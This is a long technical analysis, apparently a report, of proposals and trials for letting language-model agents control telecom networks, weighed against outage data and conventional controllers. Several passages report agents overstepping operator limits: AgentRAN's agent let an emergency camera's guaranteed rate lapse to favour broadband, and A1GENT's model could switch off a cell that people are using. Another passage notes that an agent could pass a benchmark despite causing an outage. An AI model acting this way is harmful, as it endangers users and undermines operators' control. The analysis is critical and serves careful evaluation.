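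Faulty changes contributed to about 14% of incidents but about 30% of the lost user hours, more than any other technical cause. Each such incident caused an average loss of about 20 million user hours, compared with 8 million for a cut cable. A bad update can affect every piece of equipment that receives it, while a digger damages one cable.

ENISA attributes 90% of lost user hours in 2021 to human error and 88% in 2023 to system failure. The shares vary so much that a few very large outages must dominate each year's total. One good year is therefore weak evidence that an operator has become more reliable.

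A rough calculation from these totals shows that the average European customer does not get five nines. The 1,743 million user hours lost in 2024 come to almost four hours for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Many people have several connections and may be counted more than once, but even if everyone had three, each connection would have lost about 77 minutes, nearly 15 times the five-nines allowance. Faulty changes alone would account for about 23 of those minutes. These figures leave out less serious incidents, which the agency does not record.

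That gives advocates of language models a reasonable argument. If an agent used up the whole 5.26 minutes but prevented most outages from faulty changes, customers would be better off on average. But the calculation holds only if the agent prevents those outages instead of adding its own, and it leaves out emergency calls.

Many outages have little to do with network control. Portugal's regulator recorded 87 incidents in 2025, mostly from power cuts and natural events, according to Lisboeta News' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026). Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) covered a further failure at Optus, which iTnews' *Optus outage attributed to hardware failure at exchange* reported as a hardware fault. Better control can speed up recovery from such events but cannot prevent them.

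### Language models or better checks

In each of the five outages, a simple measure might have prevented the failure or shortened it. Rogers needed a cap on routing information. AT&T needed a lock to block unreviewed changes, which it has since introduced. Optus could have placed a test call, and Telstra could have compared the server's date with an independent clock. AWS could have repeated its check immediately before overwriting the plan. None of these measures needs a language model, and an operator would want all of them if an agent were making the changes. The outages are much more direct evidence for automatic checks than for a new kind of controller.

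The missing check is easy to name afterwards, though, and *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* criticises Schott's review on these grounds. The review lists ten mistakes and blames a lack of care and discipline. According to the post, the engineer correctly carried out the chosen, reviewed procedure, and the review never establishes why Nokia chose it. An operator has to decide on its checks before it knows which fault will occur. Some existing checks also failed, including Optus's reviewers and alarms and Telstra's top risk category. Another sign-off would probably have achieved little in either case.

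Language models might help with the parts of this work that require a lot of reading. In October 2025, nine months before its outage, Telstra's staff saw that the Melbourne server was getting its time from a source unexpectedly low in the timing hierarchy. They switched on the GPS card as a workaround and did not open a ticket to investigate. A model that processed supplier notices, fault reports and planned procedures together might have identified that the card needed an update before anyone restarted it. This is plausible but speculative, and the model would not need permission to change anything.

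An agent that did have permission would work from the same records as the staff, and those records are often poor. Technology Audit Partners found no central record of how Telstra had configured its timing servers. ACMA (2025) investigated an earlier incident in which Telstra's staff mistook a live emergency service for a test service and skipped the usual precautions. A language model that read the same misleading label could easily make the same mistake.

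An agent could also make the mistake more often than staff do, simply because it acts more often. Suppose an operator's staff make 50 changes a day and five a year are harmful, or one in 3,650. An agent with the same error rate that made 1,000 changes a day would cause 100 harmful changes a year. It would have to be 20 times as reliable per change to do no more harm than the staff. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's risk if the agent only makes small adjustments to single cells while the staff upgrade firewalls. An operator can correct for this by using its own change records to work out, for each type of change, how many it makes in a year and how many user minutes of lost service they cause.

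## Deciding what the language model may control

Once an operator has sorted its changes by type, it can decide how much of each type to leave to a language model. That depends on how quickly the network needs a decision and how much damage a wrong one can do. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) explains that in O-RAN, faster loops use finer measurements from a smaller area, while the slow controller uses longer-term statistics from many cells. These two considerations conflict because a language model has time to answer in the slow loop, but a wrong policy there can reach far more customers.

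### Response times

*Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (2026) timed models that turn an operator's request into a control decision and found median response times from 0.286 to 2.35 seconds. In the test network that Elkael and colleagues used for ALLSTaR, the scheduler had about 0.4 milliseconds to finish its work in each slot. Even the fastest model would take about 700 times that long.

In the middle band, where a loop must finish within a second, the slowest responses matter more than the median. When the models ran on remote servers, the slowest 1% of responses took at least 2.16 seconds for the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 0.472 seconds for Jev-1.13.0, a specialised decision model. The paper places both remotely hosted models in the slow band but describes the middle band as possible if operators run the models themselves. *Symbiotic Agents* (Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein,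 2025) reports a loop of 82 milliseconds with small models.

The model has less than the full second to answer, because collecting measurements, sending messages and carrying out the change also take time, as Li and colleagues point out in their review. Smaller models answer sooner but less accurately, according to *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026). On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rank highest for capability at their highest settings, but two small models, Tiny Aya Global and Phi-4 Multimodal, start answering soonest. An operator should therefore take accuracy and response time figures from tests of the same model.

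The agent that makes 1,000 changes a day has about 86 seconds between changes, and two seconds is a small part of that. An agent that decides once a second would sometimes still be working on one decision when the next two were due.

### How delay and variable answers destabilise a loop

Suppose a controller balances the load between two neighbouring cells, and cell A has 40 phones too many. At each step, the controller moves a fraction g of the excess that it measured:

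new excess = old excess − g × measured excess

If the measurement is fresh and g is 1, the controller moves 40 phones and the cells are balanced. If every measurement is one step old, the controller moves 40 phones, but the next measurement still shows 40 too many, so it moves another 40 and leaves cell A 40 short. The measurement after that shows a balanced cell, so the controller does nothing. It then moves 40 phones back in each of the next two steps. Cell A's excess goes 40, 0, −40, −40, 0, 40 and repeats, even though each decision is right for the measurement the controller received. If the measurements are two steps old, the swings grow, and cell A has 120 phones too many after seven steps.

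The usual remedy is to correct only a fraction g of the excess at each step. If the measurements are d steps old, the loop settles only if g is less than 2 sin(π ÷ (4d + 2)), with the angle in radians.

| Age of the measurement, in steps | g must be less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

A measurement's age includes both the model's response time and the time a change takes to show its effect. Gajjar and Shah note that a change in a base station's scheduling layer may take minutes to appear as a fault in the transport network, so even a slow agent can act on outdated measurements. If effects take five minutes to appear and the agent adjusts the same cells every 86 seconds, its measurements are three or four steps old, and it should correct no more than about a third of the excess each time.

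Variable answers are a separate problem because a language model in effect sets g again at every step, and may set it differently for the same measurements. Engineers can choose a fixed g and test it, but with a language model, a loop that settled during testing may not settle in use.

The model can also be wrong. If measurements are fresh and a conventional program removes half the excess at each step, but the model's errors add as many as 10 phones each time, the excess shrinks until it is no more than 20. At 20, the program's correction cancels the largest possible error. Du and Chan generalise this reasoning in their survey of language models in networked control. They treat a slow answer as a delay, a failed request as a lost message (the controller keeps its last setting) and a hallucination (a confident but unfounded output) as a disturbance. If the fast loop is stable without the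 model and the model's errors have a known limit, the system stays near its target, and how near depends on that limit.

Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because nobody has established the limit. A model can be confident when it is wrong, so engineers can't infer its error rate from the probabilities it assigns to its own output. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* also found no formal stability analysis of radio networks with a language model in the loop. A guardrail can impose a limit from outside, like AgentRAN's cap of 3 decibels per adjustment, but a cap on each step doesn't prevent several wrong steps in the same direction, and five 3-decibel steps would move the target by 15 decibels.

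### Four levels of authority

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, review research on language models that help run networks and cloud services. They rank the authority of such systems on four levels. They found 13 systems that researchers had evaluated on operational tasks.

| Rung | What the system may do | What it needs first | Systems found |
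|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise, suggest queries | A source for each observation | 1 |
| Analyst | Also query live data and diagnose faults | A record of the evidence, a search for contradictions, a handover to staff when in doubt | 7 |
| Planner and executor | Draft changes and apply a few approved kinds | Checks outside the model, a staged rollout, a plan for reversing the change | 5 |
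| Closed loop | Measure, decide and act continuously within narrow limits | Constant monitoring, automatic reversal, regular audits | 0 |

For each rung, Bilal and colleagues propose a template for an "operational assurance contract" that lists the tools the model may use, the evidence it must collect before acting, the checks it cannot bypass, the procedure for introducing, reversing and recording changes, and the budgets for time, cost and risk. For the agent that makes 1,000 changes a day, a contract might allow it to read measurements from every cell but adjust only the handover settings of one pair of cells at a time. The agent might need recent measurements from both cells and a separate program's approval before each change. It might also lose its permission to act after three harmful changes in a month. No study has yet shown that systems with such contracts cause fewer outages.

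This agent has to be on the top rung because it acts so often. If an engineer needed three minutes to review each change, 1,000 changes a day would take 50 hours to review. An operator that wants a person to approve every change must therefore have the agent make far fewer.

There is less operational evidence for language models that are given more control. Researchers had connected five of the seven analysts to production systems, but only one of the five planner-executors had evidence from an operational case. Evidence for the other four came from testbeds and similar controlled settings. None of the 13 studies tested the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, applying it and reversing it. AgentRAN does close the loop, but in its developers' own tests on a laboratory network.

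The review's counts are small, and it did not have two people classify each study independently. It also acknowledges that companies may run systems they have never described publicly. The empty top rung therefore doesn't show that closed-loop control fails, but an operator that wants it can't rely on published evidence and will have to produce its own.

An agent doesn't need the same authority over every setting. Bilal and colleagues suggest a score for each proposed change:

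risk = α × reach + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

Reach is how much of the network the change could affect, novelty is how much it differs from changes known to be safe, and test coverage is how much of the affected configuration the tests exercise. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. Such a sum has a weakness, because low novelty can offset enormous reach. Similarly, the risk rating of Rogers' disastrous change was lowered after a run of smooth phases. A safer rule would limit the agent's authority by reach alone. The agent could then adjust single cells without review, where the budget allows about one harmful change in 200, but only propose changes to central routers, where the budget allows about one in 2 million.

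### The case for a central role

Gajjar and Shah want to give language models much more authority than most operators would now consider. Today's radio networks use narrow models, each trained for one task, such as predicting where users will move. Gajjar and Shah would keep these models as tools and have a language model control them. Their main objections to narrow models are that they work in isolation, break down in unfamiliar conditions, and can't interpret an operator's intent.

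Programs that work in isolation do conflict. One may save energy by reducing capacity while another raises capacity to increase data rates, and the network can swing back and forth as each undoes the other's work. A central language model can resolve such conflicts, but so can a fixed order of priority, which is what A1GENT, a control system described below, uses. A fixed order is crude, since the right order may differ between a quiet night and an emergency, but engineers can predict its result.

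The argument about unfamiliar conditions is harder to assess. A narrow model can produce confident and badly wrong outputs in a situation missing from its training data. A language model can look up the equipment's manual and compare it with the fault logs, which is an advantage in diagnosis. However, Gajjar and Shah don't test whether it controls a network better in such conditions. Their one experiment compared ways of supplying data to an agent that checks test logs against 3GPP standards. When they put all the logs into the prompt, the agent got every answer wrong. A general-purpose retrieval method gave accurate results but used over 1.6 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A method designed for telecommunications was as accurate with about 81% fewer tokens, or roughly 300,000. The agent's success therefore depended heavily on how engineers selected its data.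 Bilal and colleagues also describe diagnostic programs that trace faults through a map of the network's dependencies without any language model.

Their strongest point is about intents, because narrow models only accept numbers. But it supports using a language model as a translator, which requires little authority. Even a translator should sometimes ask the operator for clarification. According to Bilal and colleagues, a request is ambiguous if two configurations both pass all the checks but send some traffic along different paths, and the system should then ask which one to use.

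To meet latency limits, Gajjar and Shah rely on the split described earlier, with large models in the slow band and small ones in the middle band. This works in the slow band. In the middle band, the response times above make it possible but tight, and they list model compression as an unsolved problem. Faster hardware also won't solve the problem of testing. Engineers tested each narrow model with a particular goal, and if a small language model rewrites that goal, as Gajjar and Shah propose, the old tests may no longer apply.

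Their answer to hallucination is that the network should treat the model's output as a proposal. A program would check it against formal rules and 3GPP standards, and a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the network) would predict its effects. This is the right structure, but much of the system's reliability then depends on the rules and the simulation rather than the model. The change that brought down Rogers' network was a valid configuration, so a check against standards alone would probably have passed it.

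Gajjar and Shah also consider whether conventional self-organising networks, which tune themselves by rules, are already good enough. They object that when a new kind of fault occurs, such a network can only raise an alarm for a person. The operator of a safety-critical network may want exactly that, at least until a language model has proved better than the person at handling new faults. Gajjar and Shah themselves conclude that without provable limits on its behaviour, a network run by agents will remain "too vulnerable for real-world deployment".

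### Three ways to divide the work

Most designs combine a language model with conventional programs, and their developers often describe the result as deterministic or trustworthy. To judge such a claim, an engineer has to check the design for every decision that could differ if the same situation arose twice.

**Typed policies.** Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Open RAN*, present A1GENT, in which a language model writes policies for other programs to enforce. A typed policy is a form with fixed fields, each with a permitted range. The model chooses a priority, such as service quality, load or energy, and then fills in the numbers. For example, load balancing works by making phones switch to a neighbouring cell slightly sooner or later, and the size of each adjustment is:

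step = 0.5 + w × (1.5 − 0.5) decibels

Here w is the weight given to load balancing. A weight of 0.6 produces a step of 1.1 decibels, and any weight between 0 and 1 keeps the step between 0.5 and 1.5 decibels. A program checks the form and limits how fast its values can change. If the model answers too late or incorrectly, a simple formula supplies the values instead.

Three xApps then act on the policies about once a second. One moves phones with poor service to better cells, another balances load, and the third switches idle cells off and on. A merging program removes duplicate requests, applies the fixed order of priority, and enforces waiting times and a minimum number of active cells.

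The paper calls this fast part of the system deterministic, but in its published algorithms all three xApps send prompts to the language model. The model's reply can change which cell a phone moves to, which pairs of cells the load balancer handles first, and which heavy user it moves. Most importantly, the energy program proposes switching off a cell if the cell passes the idle tests *or* the model recommends it. The model can therefore start the shutdown of a cell that people are using, and energy saving has the highest priority. Replacing "or" with "and" would fix this, because the model could then only block a shutdown. The xApps also don't wait for the model, so the result may depend on whether a reply arrives in time.

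Li, Xu and colleagues tested A1GENT in a simulation with nine cells and 20 devices. During a simulated emergency, it raised the data rate at the 10th percentile from 0.28 to 0.34 Mbit/s and lowered the rate at the 90th percentile from 2.23 to 1.08 Mbit/s. They compared A1GENT with an ordinary handover rule, so the result doesn't show how much the language model contributed beyond the conventional programs.

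A language model can be paired with an optimiser, a program that finds the best solution to a numerical problem. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein do this in two kinds of agent, one for radio control and one that negotiates service agreements between companies sharing a network, and report up to five times less error. Du and Chan describe LanguageMPC, a similar arrangement for driving in which the model adjusts the parameters of a conventional controller.

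In the earlier emergency camera example, the language model might specify a minimum rate for each camera and a weight for every other service. The optimiser would then calculate how to share the cell's capacity. If the cameras needed more than the cell can carry, the optimiser would report that no solution exists.

A deterministic optimiser gives the same answer whenever it receives the same problem, but the language model may turn the same request into a different problem each time. It may choose different weights and limits, leave out different things, or pick a different camera to get less than it needs when there is no solution. Omissions are especially dangerous because the optimiser applies only the limits it is given. If the model doesn't reserve capacity for emergency calls, the optimiser will give that capacity to the cameras. An operator should therefore enter such limits itself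 and prevent the model from editing them.

**Code written in advance.** In ALLSTaR, the language model writes the scheduler before it goes into service. Elkael and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, write 14 published schedulers five times each. It wrote the five schedulers that ignore service requirements correctly every time. The other nine are more complex and try to meet limits on delay, and only 16 of the 45 attempts at them were correct. The faulty programs passed the pipeline's basic tests, which don't check whether the code follows the published method. In one case, the model often assumed that the scheduler runs every 10 milliseconds, when it actually runs every half millisecond. A second language model reviewed the code and correctly reported the errors in 25 of the 29 faulty programs. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

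With ALLSTaR, the variation lies mainly in which program the model writes. Elkael and colleagues found that the best way to deal with a fault was to run the process again and hope for a better program, which works only if someone can recognise one. Once engineers have chosen a program and frozen it, they can test it for as long as they like, which they can't do with decisions that a model has yet to make. This makes ALLSTaR's approach the easiest of the three to assure, provided that the operator does freeze the code. But the system can also assemble a new scheduler whenever an operator types a request, and the code for each new scheduler has to be checked again.

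Correct code can still implement a poor decision. One published scheduler is described as favouring users at the edge of a cell, but in the laboratory it gave one such device 11.1 Mbit/s, compared with 13.3 under the ordinary proportional-fair rule. In another test, the researchers asked for a scheduler that gave 80% of the spectrum to devices with bursts of traffic and kept their delays below 50 milliseconds, with "some degree of fairness" for the rest. The scheduler met the delay target for the two devices with bursts of traffic, delivering 95% of their packets within about 25 milliseconds. For the other three devices, the 95th-percentile delay was between 11 and 29 seconds, far too long for a phone call.

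## What trials of language-model control have measured

A trial that measured only the delay target would have recorded ALLSTaR's scheduler as a success. Many trials of language-model control also lack a comparison with a conventional program on the same task, so an operator can learn from them that an agent works, but not whether it works better than a script.

### An emergency on a laboratory network

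Elkael and colleagues tested AgentRAN on an indoor 5G network with real radio equipment and three commercial modems. Two modems represented home broadband customers with mains power, and the third the battery-powered cameras. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, made the decisions without training on the network. Its prompt contained its role, the operator's instructions, the permitted range for each setting, its recent decisions and the last ten measurements.

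For the first 300 seconds, the operator asked for the highest total data rate with no limits on anyone, and each modem received about 20 Mbit/s. The operator then announced an emergency in which the cameras needed at least 30 Mbit/s. The scheduling agent capped the broadband modems, and the camera modem's rate rose to 30–40 Mbit/s.

About 50 seconds later, the agent, which had been gradually giving capacity back to the broadband customers, raised their cap too far, and the camera's rate fell below the required 30 Mbit/s. When the measurements showed the shortfall, the agent cut the cap sharply, which restored the camera's rate. At 600 seconds, the operator announced that the incident was over and asked the system to save the camera's battery. The power agent lowered its target by the maximum of 3 decibels in each of several consecutive cycles, and the camera modem used about 200 milliwatts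 less than during the emergency.

Elkael and colleagues rightly present the correction as effective closed-loop control. But the operator had asked for 30 Mbit/s because lives were at risk, and the agent jeopardized that rate to speed up home broadband. The guardrails couldn't prevent this because they kept the broadband cap between 3 and 100 Mbit/s without accounting for what the camera was receiving. In every slot, a conventional scheduler with a guaranteed minimum rate would serve the camera first if it fell below that rate, and share out only the remaining capacity. It wouldn't have to find the limit by trial and error.

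Elkael and colleagues did not test such a scheduler. They argue that a direct comparison is difficult because earlier controllers can't process requests in ordinary language. That limitation affects only the translation of the request. Once the manager agent had turned the request into a minimum of 30 Mbit/s, a conventional program could have taken over the control, and the researchers could have compared its results with the agent's.

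The published measurements come from a single run. The researchers repeated the test ten times and found consistent behaviour, and in every run the manager agent's instructions contained the information the other agents needed. The researchers don't report how long the camera's rate stayed too low or in how many runs this happened. All ten runs used the same small network and the same three phases, so they give little evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar requests or faulty equipment.

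In AgentRAN's other experiment, the language model supervised a decision tree, a simple, conventional machine-learning program. The operator's base station shared spectrum with a neighbouring operator, which sent an alert whenever it received too much interference. Ten times a second, the decision tree predicted whether an alert would arrive within the next second. When it predicted one, the base station stopped using the 5 MHz of spectrum that overlapped with the neighbour's. A channel emulator simulated the radio paths so that the researchers could repeat the same movements ten times.

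The decision tree's training data came from a device that moved north and south, and on that route its predictions were 97% accurate. When the device turned west, accuracy fell to 43% on one stretch, worse than chance, and the neighbour received interference. The language model detected the extra alerts and started retraining the tree on recent data. The retrained tree was 95% accurate on both routes.

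This is a sensible job for a language model because the model rarely has to act and a test can check the new predictor before it goes into service. But a fixed rule that retrained the tree whenever its accuracy fell below 90% could probably have done the same, since the system could easily calculate accuracy from the alerts that had arrived. Elkael and colleagues didn't compare the model with such a rule. If the 95% refers to individual predictions, the retrained tree was still wrong about once every two seconds.

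### Ten actions among fifty queries

*MX-AI* (Chatzistefanidis, Leone and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% action accuracy in a test on a laboratory 5G network with three devices. Only ten of the 50 queries were actions. The other 40 were questions about the network, such as how many devices were connected, and the best model's answers scored 4.1 out of 5.

MX-AI supported only ten actions, such as creating a network, deleting a device or setting a service's data rate to 10 Mbit/s. The model chose a tool and filled in the names and numbers, and ordinary software carried out the change. With GPT-4.1, this took 8.8 seconds on average, which is fast enough only for the slow control band.

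Ten successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed one action in 20 would get all ten right about 60% of the time. The actions also seem to have been easy. A small version of Llama 3.2 scored 1.9 out of 5 on the questions but performed every action correctly, in 1.3 seconds. Of the seven models with reported results, only Mistral 7B failed, getting none of the actions right because it misused the tools.

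The researchers also timed people on such tasks. With a large model on local hardware, the agent typically took a little over ten seconds to start an action, which was competitive with experts, who had to find the right file, edit it and enter a command. The comparison doesn't cover mistakes, and it leaves out the obvious alternative of a menu with the same ten actions, which would need no language model.

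### When a conventional program did the same task

Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein did include conventional controllers when they tested their symbiotic agents, which pair a language model with an optimiser. They took signal quality from 78 vehicle journeys and reproduced it on a laboratory 5G network, where total capacity fell from 120 to 30 Mbit/s in areas with poor coverage. The controller had to keep one service at 20 Mbit/s, give or take 5. The conventional program was a proportional controller, which adjusts the service's share of the spectrum in proportion to the shortfall:

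new share = current share + K × (target rate − current rate)

With a gain K of 0.75 and a current rate of 12 Mbit/s, the controller adds 0.75 × 8 = 6 percentage points. The best K depends on signal quality. In the symbiotic design, the language model changes only K, and only when the controller has been taking more than two steps on average to reach the target. In one example, the model raised K from 0.3 to 0.7 and, after the signal worsened, raised it to 1.5 in two steps.

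| Controller | Error, Mbit/s |
|---|---|
| Proportional controller, well tuned by hand | 4.5 |
| Proportional controller with one of seven language models | 4.3 to 4.8 |
| Proportional controller, badly tuned | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 48.0 |

The fivefold improvement the paper reports is over language models working alone. Compared with a well-tuned conventional controller, the language model made practically no difference. Its advantage is that no person had to do the tuning, which matters to an operator with thousands of cells. Two very small models did the tuning badly, with errors of 11.8 and 21.7 Mbit/s.

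Conventional programs can also tune a controller automatically. Engineers have long done this with gain scheduling, in which a program uses a table to look up the right K for the current conditions. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein didn't test gain scheduling, but they did test two other automatic methods, Bayesian optimisation and Q-learning, and both performed much worse than the proportional controller.

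Their negotiating agents produced a similar result. When the agents bargained for companies over the data rate of a shared network, GPT-4o alone missed the best agreement by 9.0 Mbit/s on average. Adding an optimiser to narrow the range of offers reduced the gap to 0.6 Mbit/s, but a well-tuned optimiser without a language model missed by only 0.9 Mbit/s.

Veronese, Zhang and colleagues at the French operator Orange and Université Paris-Saclay made a more direct comparison in *AICOM*. They tested three methods of changing the settings for a data network, such as the internet or a company's private network, in a laboratory 5G core. The task requires consistent changes to several programs. They ran each method 100 times, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model.

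| Method | Complete successes | Average time to prepare the change | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 100% | 58 seconds | $0.003 |
| Agent with written instructions | 100% | 81 seconds | $0.005 |
| Agent without instructions | 0% | – | – |

The fixed workflow has a model cost, presumably because the system still used the language model to interpret the request. On average, the agent without instructions configured 44% of the programs it was supposed to change. A half-finished change can be worse than no change, because different parts of the core then work from different settings.

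With instructions, the agent matched the workflow's success rate but was slower and more expensive, and its completion times varied much more. Handling one change at a time, it would barely keep up with the 1,000 changes a day in the running example. More importantly, an engineer who can write out every step for the agent can usually script them instead.

A fixed workflow can't handle a task it wasn't written for. Veronese and colleagues therefore asked the system to learn how to create a network slice, a separate virtual network for a particular service, with no prior knowledge. After each attempt, a checker listed the errors and the model tried again. The model produced a correct configuration within ten attempts in 70% of the tests. However, the checker knew all the rules for a valid slice, and an operator facing an unfamiliar task may not have such a checker.

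Control engineers have also compared language models with established methods in industrial plants. In *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), a language model and a version of the Ziegler–Nichols method each tuned the controller of a chemical reactor. The Ziegler–Nichols version makes the reactor oscillate slightly, measures the oscillation and calculates the settings from a formula. The accumulated error was 0.106 with this method and 0.162 with the language model, compared with a near-optimal 0.102. The paper concludes that a language model is unnecessary for simple loops of this kind. The results were closer in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025). The best language-model controller followed a target temperature about as well as model predictive control, a conventional method that plans several moves ahead, but used the heater and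 fan more.

The choice of baseline can easily make a trial's result misleading. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) guards against this by comparing four versions of a control system for a distillation column. The first uses simple controllers, the second replaces them with model predictive control, the third adds a language model that proposes targets, and the fourth adds a program that checks the proposals. Model predictive control alone reduced the error score from 0.836 to 0.122. If the researchers had compared only the simple controllers with the full system, they might have credited the language model with this nearly sevenfold improvement.

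He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-RAN*, made a more careful comparison in a simulated mobile network. They kept the conventional algorithms available and removed parts of the agent's planning, memory and safety checks to see what each contributed. The complete system used 8.83% less of the network's resources on average than conventional baselines. However, the planner can be either a language model or an equivalent reasoning program, so the saving is stronger evidence for planning and checking than for language models.

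*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which repairs problems in a simulated power grid. The agent recalculates the power flows after each action and stops when the grid is within its limits or after 50 attempts. In one example, it disconnected a line, found that the voltage was too high at two points and lowered the generators' settings. The paper compares it with a language model that had only one attempt. The optimisation programs that grid operators already have for calculating such adjustments would have been a harder test. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) allows fairer comparisons because it applies the same hidden checks to fixed rules, agents, and agents that need a person's approval.

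### Agents that decline to act

A wrong change and a refusal to make one lower a success rate equally, but a refusal is much safer for a network because it leaves the settings unchanged and an engineer can take over. Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) designed the system in *MeshAgent* around this difference. It handles requests about data centres, traffic and cloud services, such as adding a switch while keeping capacity balanced. The language model writes a program that analyses or edits a map of the network in a simulator.

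Zhou and colleagues give the model a set of rules, each with a short test. For example, one model deleted a switch but left its ports behind, which broke a rule that nothing in the network may be disconnected from the rest. When a program fails a test, the model receives the error and can make up to five corrections. If the program passes, the system calculates a confidence score:

confidence = 0.5 × consistency + 0.5 × (1 − corrections ÷ 5)

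Consistency measures how similar the model's successive answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system withholds any answer with a score below 0.7. With a consistency of 0.9, an answer that needed two corrections has a score of 0.75 and goes to the user. A third correction would lower the score to 0.65, and the system would withhold the answer.

The researchers ran 240 queries five times each with several models, including GPT-4o. The system answered 91% of all queries correctly, and 98% of the answers it gave were correct. Without the rules, these figures were 74% and 85%. The GPT-4o version withheld its answers to 8% to 10% of queries, and between 13% and 25% of those withheld answers were correct.

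That is a large improvement but still far from the reliability an unsupervised controller needs. If 2% of the changes made by the agent in the running example were wrong, it would make 20 wrong changes a day, while its budget allows 17 or 18 harmful ones a year. Many wrong changes would do no harm, and further checks would stop others. Zhou and colleagues also report that the GPT-4o version declined every query it would otherwise have got wrong. Their accuracy figures contradict this, because more than 1% of its answers were wrong in two of the three applications.

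The researchers then invited 20 people, including 15 interns at a large network company, to ask 200 questions of their own. The system answered 85% of the questions correctly. It declined to answer some, and 96% of the answers it gave were correct. After the researchers added rules based on the declined questions, total accuracy on the same 200 questions rose to 99%. Accuracy would probably be lower on new questions.

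No conventional program could have interpreted the questions, so there was none to compare with. Participants needed more than an hour and a half on average to write a correct solution to one of their own questions. The case for language models is strong for work like this, in which people ask unpredictable questions and can check the answers before acting on them.

Veronese and colleagues also examined how models behave when unsure. They asked three models to create a network slice, using requests in ten styles that ranged from short and clear to conversational, wordy or ambiguous. The system stored the configurations in a database but didn't apply them.

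| Model | Correct | Asked for more information | Wrong operation or configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 96.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.3% | 30.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 7B | 67.3% | 3.3% | 29.4% |

Gemini and Llama had similarly low success rates. Llama's was slightly higher, but it produced wrong results eight times as often as Gemini. Most of Gemini's failures were requests for clarification, and it produced wrong results about as rarely as Qwen. Veronese and colleagues point out that operators prefer no action to an incorrect one, and that Gemini's success rate could exceed 96% if users reworded unclear requests.

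### Configuring routers and finding faults

Benchmarks use standard sets of tasks, which makes models easier to compare. *NetArena* (2025) tested agents on network automation in software that imitates real networks. On average, the agents completed 24% of tasks correctly, and the best agent scored below 60%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are probably out of date.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *NetConfArena*, criticise NetArena's routing tasks as too simple because they involve a single router and ordinary Linux commands. Their benchmark runs manufacturers' router software in emulated networks with several devices. In one task, the agent must steer traffic for particular destinations along a chosen path. To do this, it has to write a filter that selects the right addresses, attach it to the right router and connection, choose whether it affects incoming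 or outgoing routing messages, and work out how large an adjustment to make. A mistake in any of these steps can send the traffic the wrong way, even if the routers accept every command.

Liu and colleagues ran language-model agents on 480 tasks, eight times each, for 3,840 runs in all. The agent could read the configuration, change it, run diagnostic commands, wait for the network to settle and submit its result. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved, and the agent passed only if all of them succeeded. Agents with the most capable models solved many of the tasks, but their reliability varied with the setting. Agents with weaker models often ignored details in the instructions, planned badly or gave up after an unexpected response.

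Whether an agent passes depends on the network's final state, so it could cut off half the network, repair it and still pass, even though customers would have lost service in the meantime. Liu and colleagues record each step separately, so operators can and should check for such outages. *NetAgentBench* (2026) also follows agents over several steps, on the grounds that tests with a single answer miss failures that develop as the network changes.

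Fault diagnosis is harder to test because the first report of a problem is often wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gives agents unreliable tickets from users and 22 tools for investigating an emulated network. The agents can't read the configuration files behind the emulation, so they have to find the cause by examining the running network. A language model grades their diagnoses against the known cause, and its mistakes can affect the scores.

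The best evidence from a network in everyday use comes from ShowNet, a temporary network of about 700 devices that provided internet access at a trade fair in Japan in June 2025. Nakamura and Eguchi gave 105 ShowNet engineers a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that could search design documents and run commands on the equipment (*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, 2026). They blocked it from changing configurations so that it couldn't disrupt the network. About 85% of its commands had no syntax errors. The engineers rated 389 of its 4,007 responses and found 68% of those helpful. Among specialists from equipment manufacturers, who had been told less about what the chatbot could do, the figure was 44%.

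### Results and their limits

Most of these trials used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models would presumably fail less often. The comparisons with conventional programs should stay valid longer, because Orange's fixed workflow succeeded in all 100 runs and the Ziegler–Nichols method came within 4% of the near-optimal result. Even a perfect language model could do little more than match them on those tasks. Newer models have more room to improve on unfamiliar requests, for which researchers usually had no conventional program to test.

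In the table, a live network means one that people relied on during the trial. AgentRAN and MX-AI used real radio equipment, but nobody outside the laboratory depended on it.

| Trial | Setting | Runs | Result | Live network changed? | Conventional program on the same task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRAN, emergency | Laboratory 5G network | 10 | Correct instructions in all 10; camera's minimum rate broken in the published run | No | No |
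| AgentRAN, interference | Emulated radio paths | 10 | Accuracy of 97%, then 43%, then 95% | No | No |
| MX-AI | Laboratory 5G network | 10 actions | 100% | No | No |
| Symbiotic agents, radio control | Laboratory 5G network with recorded signal quality | 78 journeys | Error of 4.3 to 4.8 Mbit/s with most models | No | Yes: 4.5 Mbit/s when well tuned |
| MeshAgent | Simulator | 240 queries, 5 times each | 91% of all queries, 98% of those answered | No | No |
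| AICOM, data network | Laboratory 5G core | 100 per method | 100% with instructions, 0% without | No | Yes: 100% |
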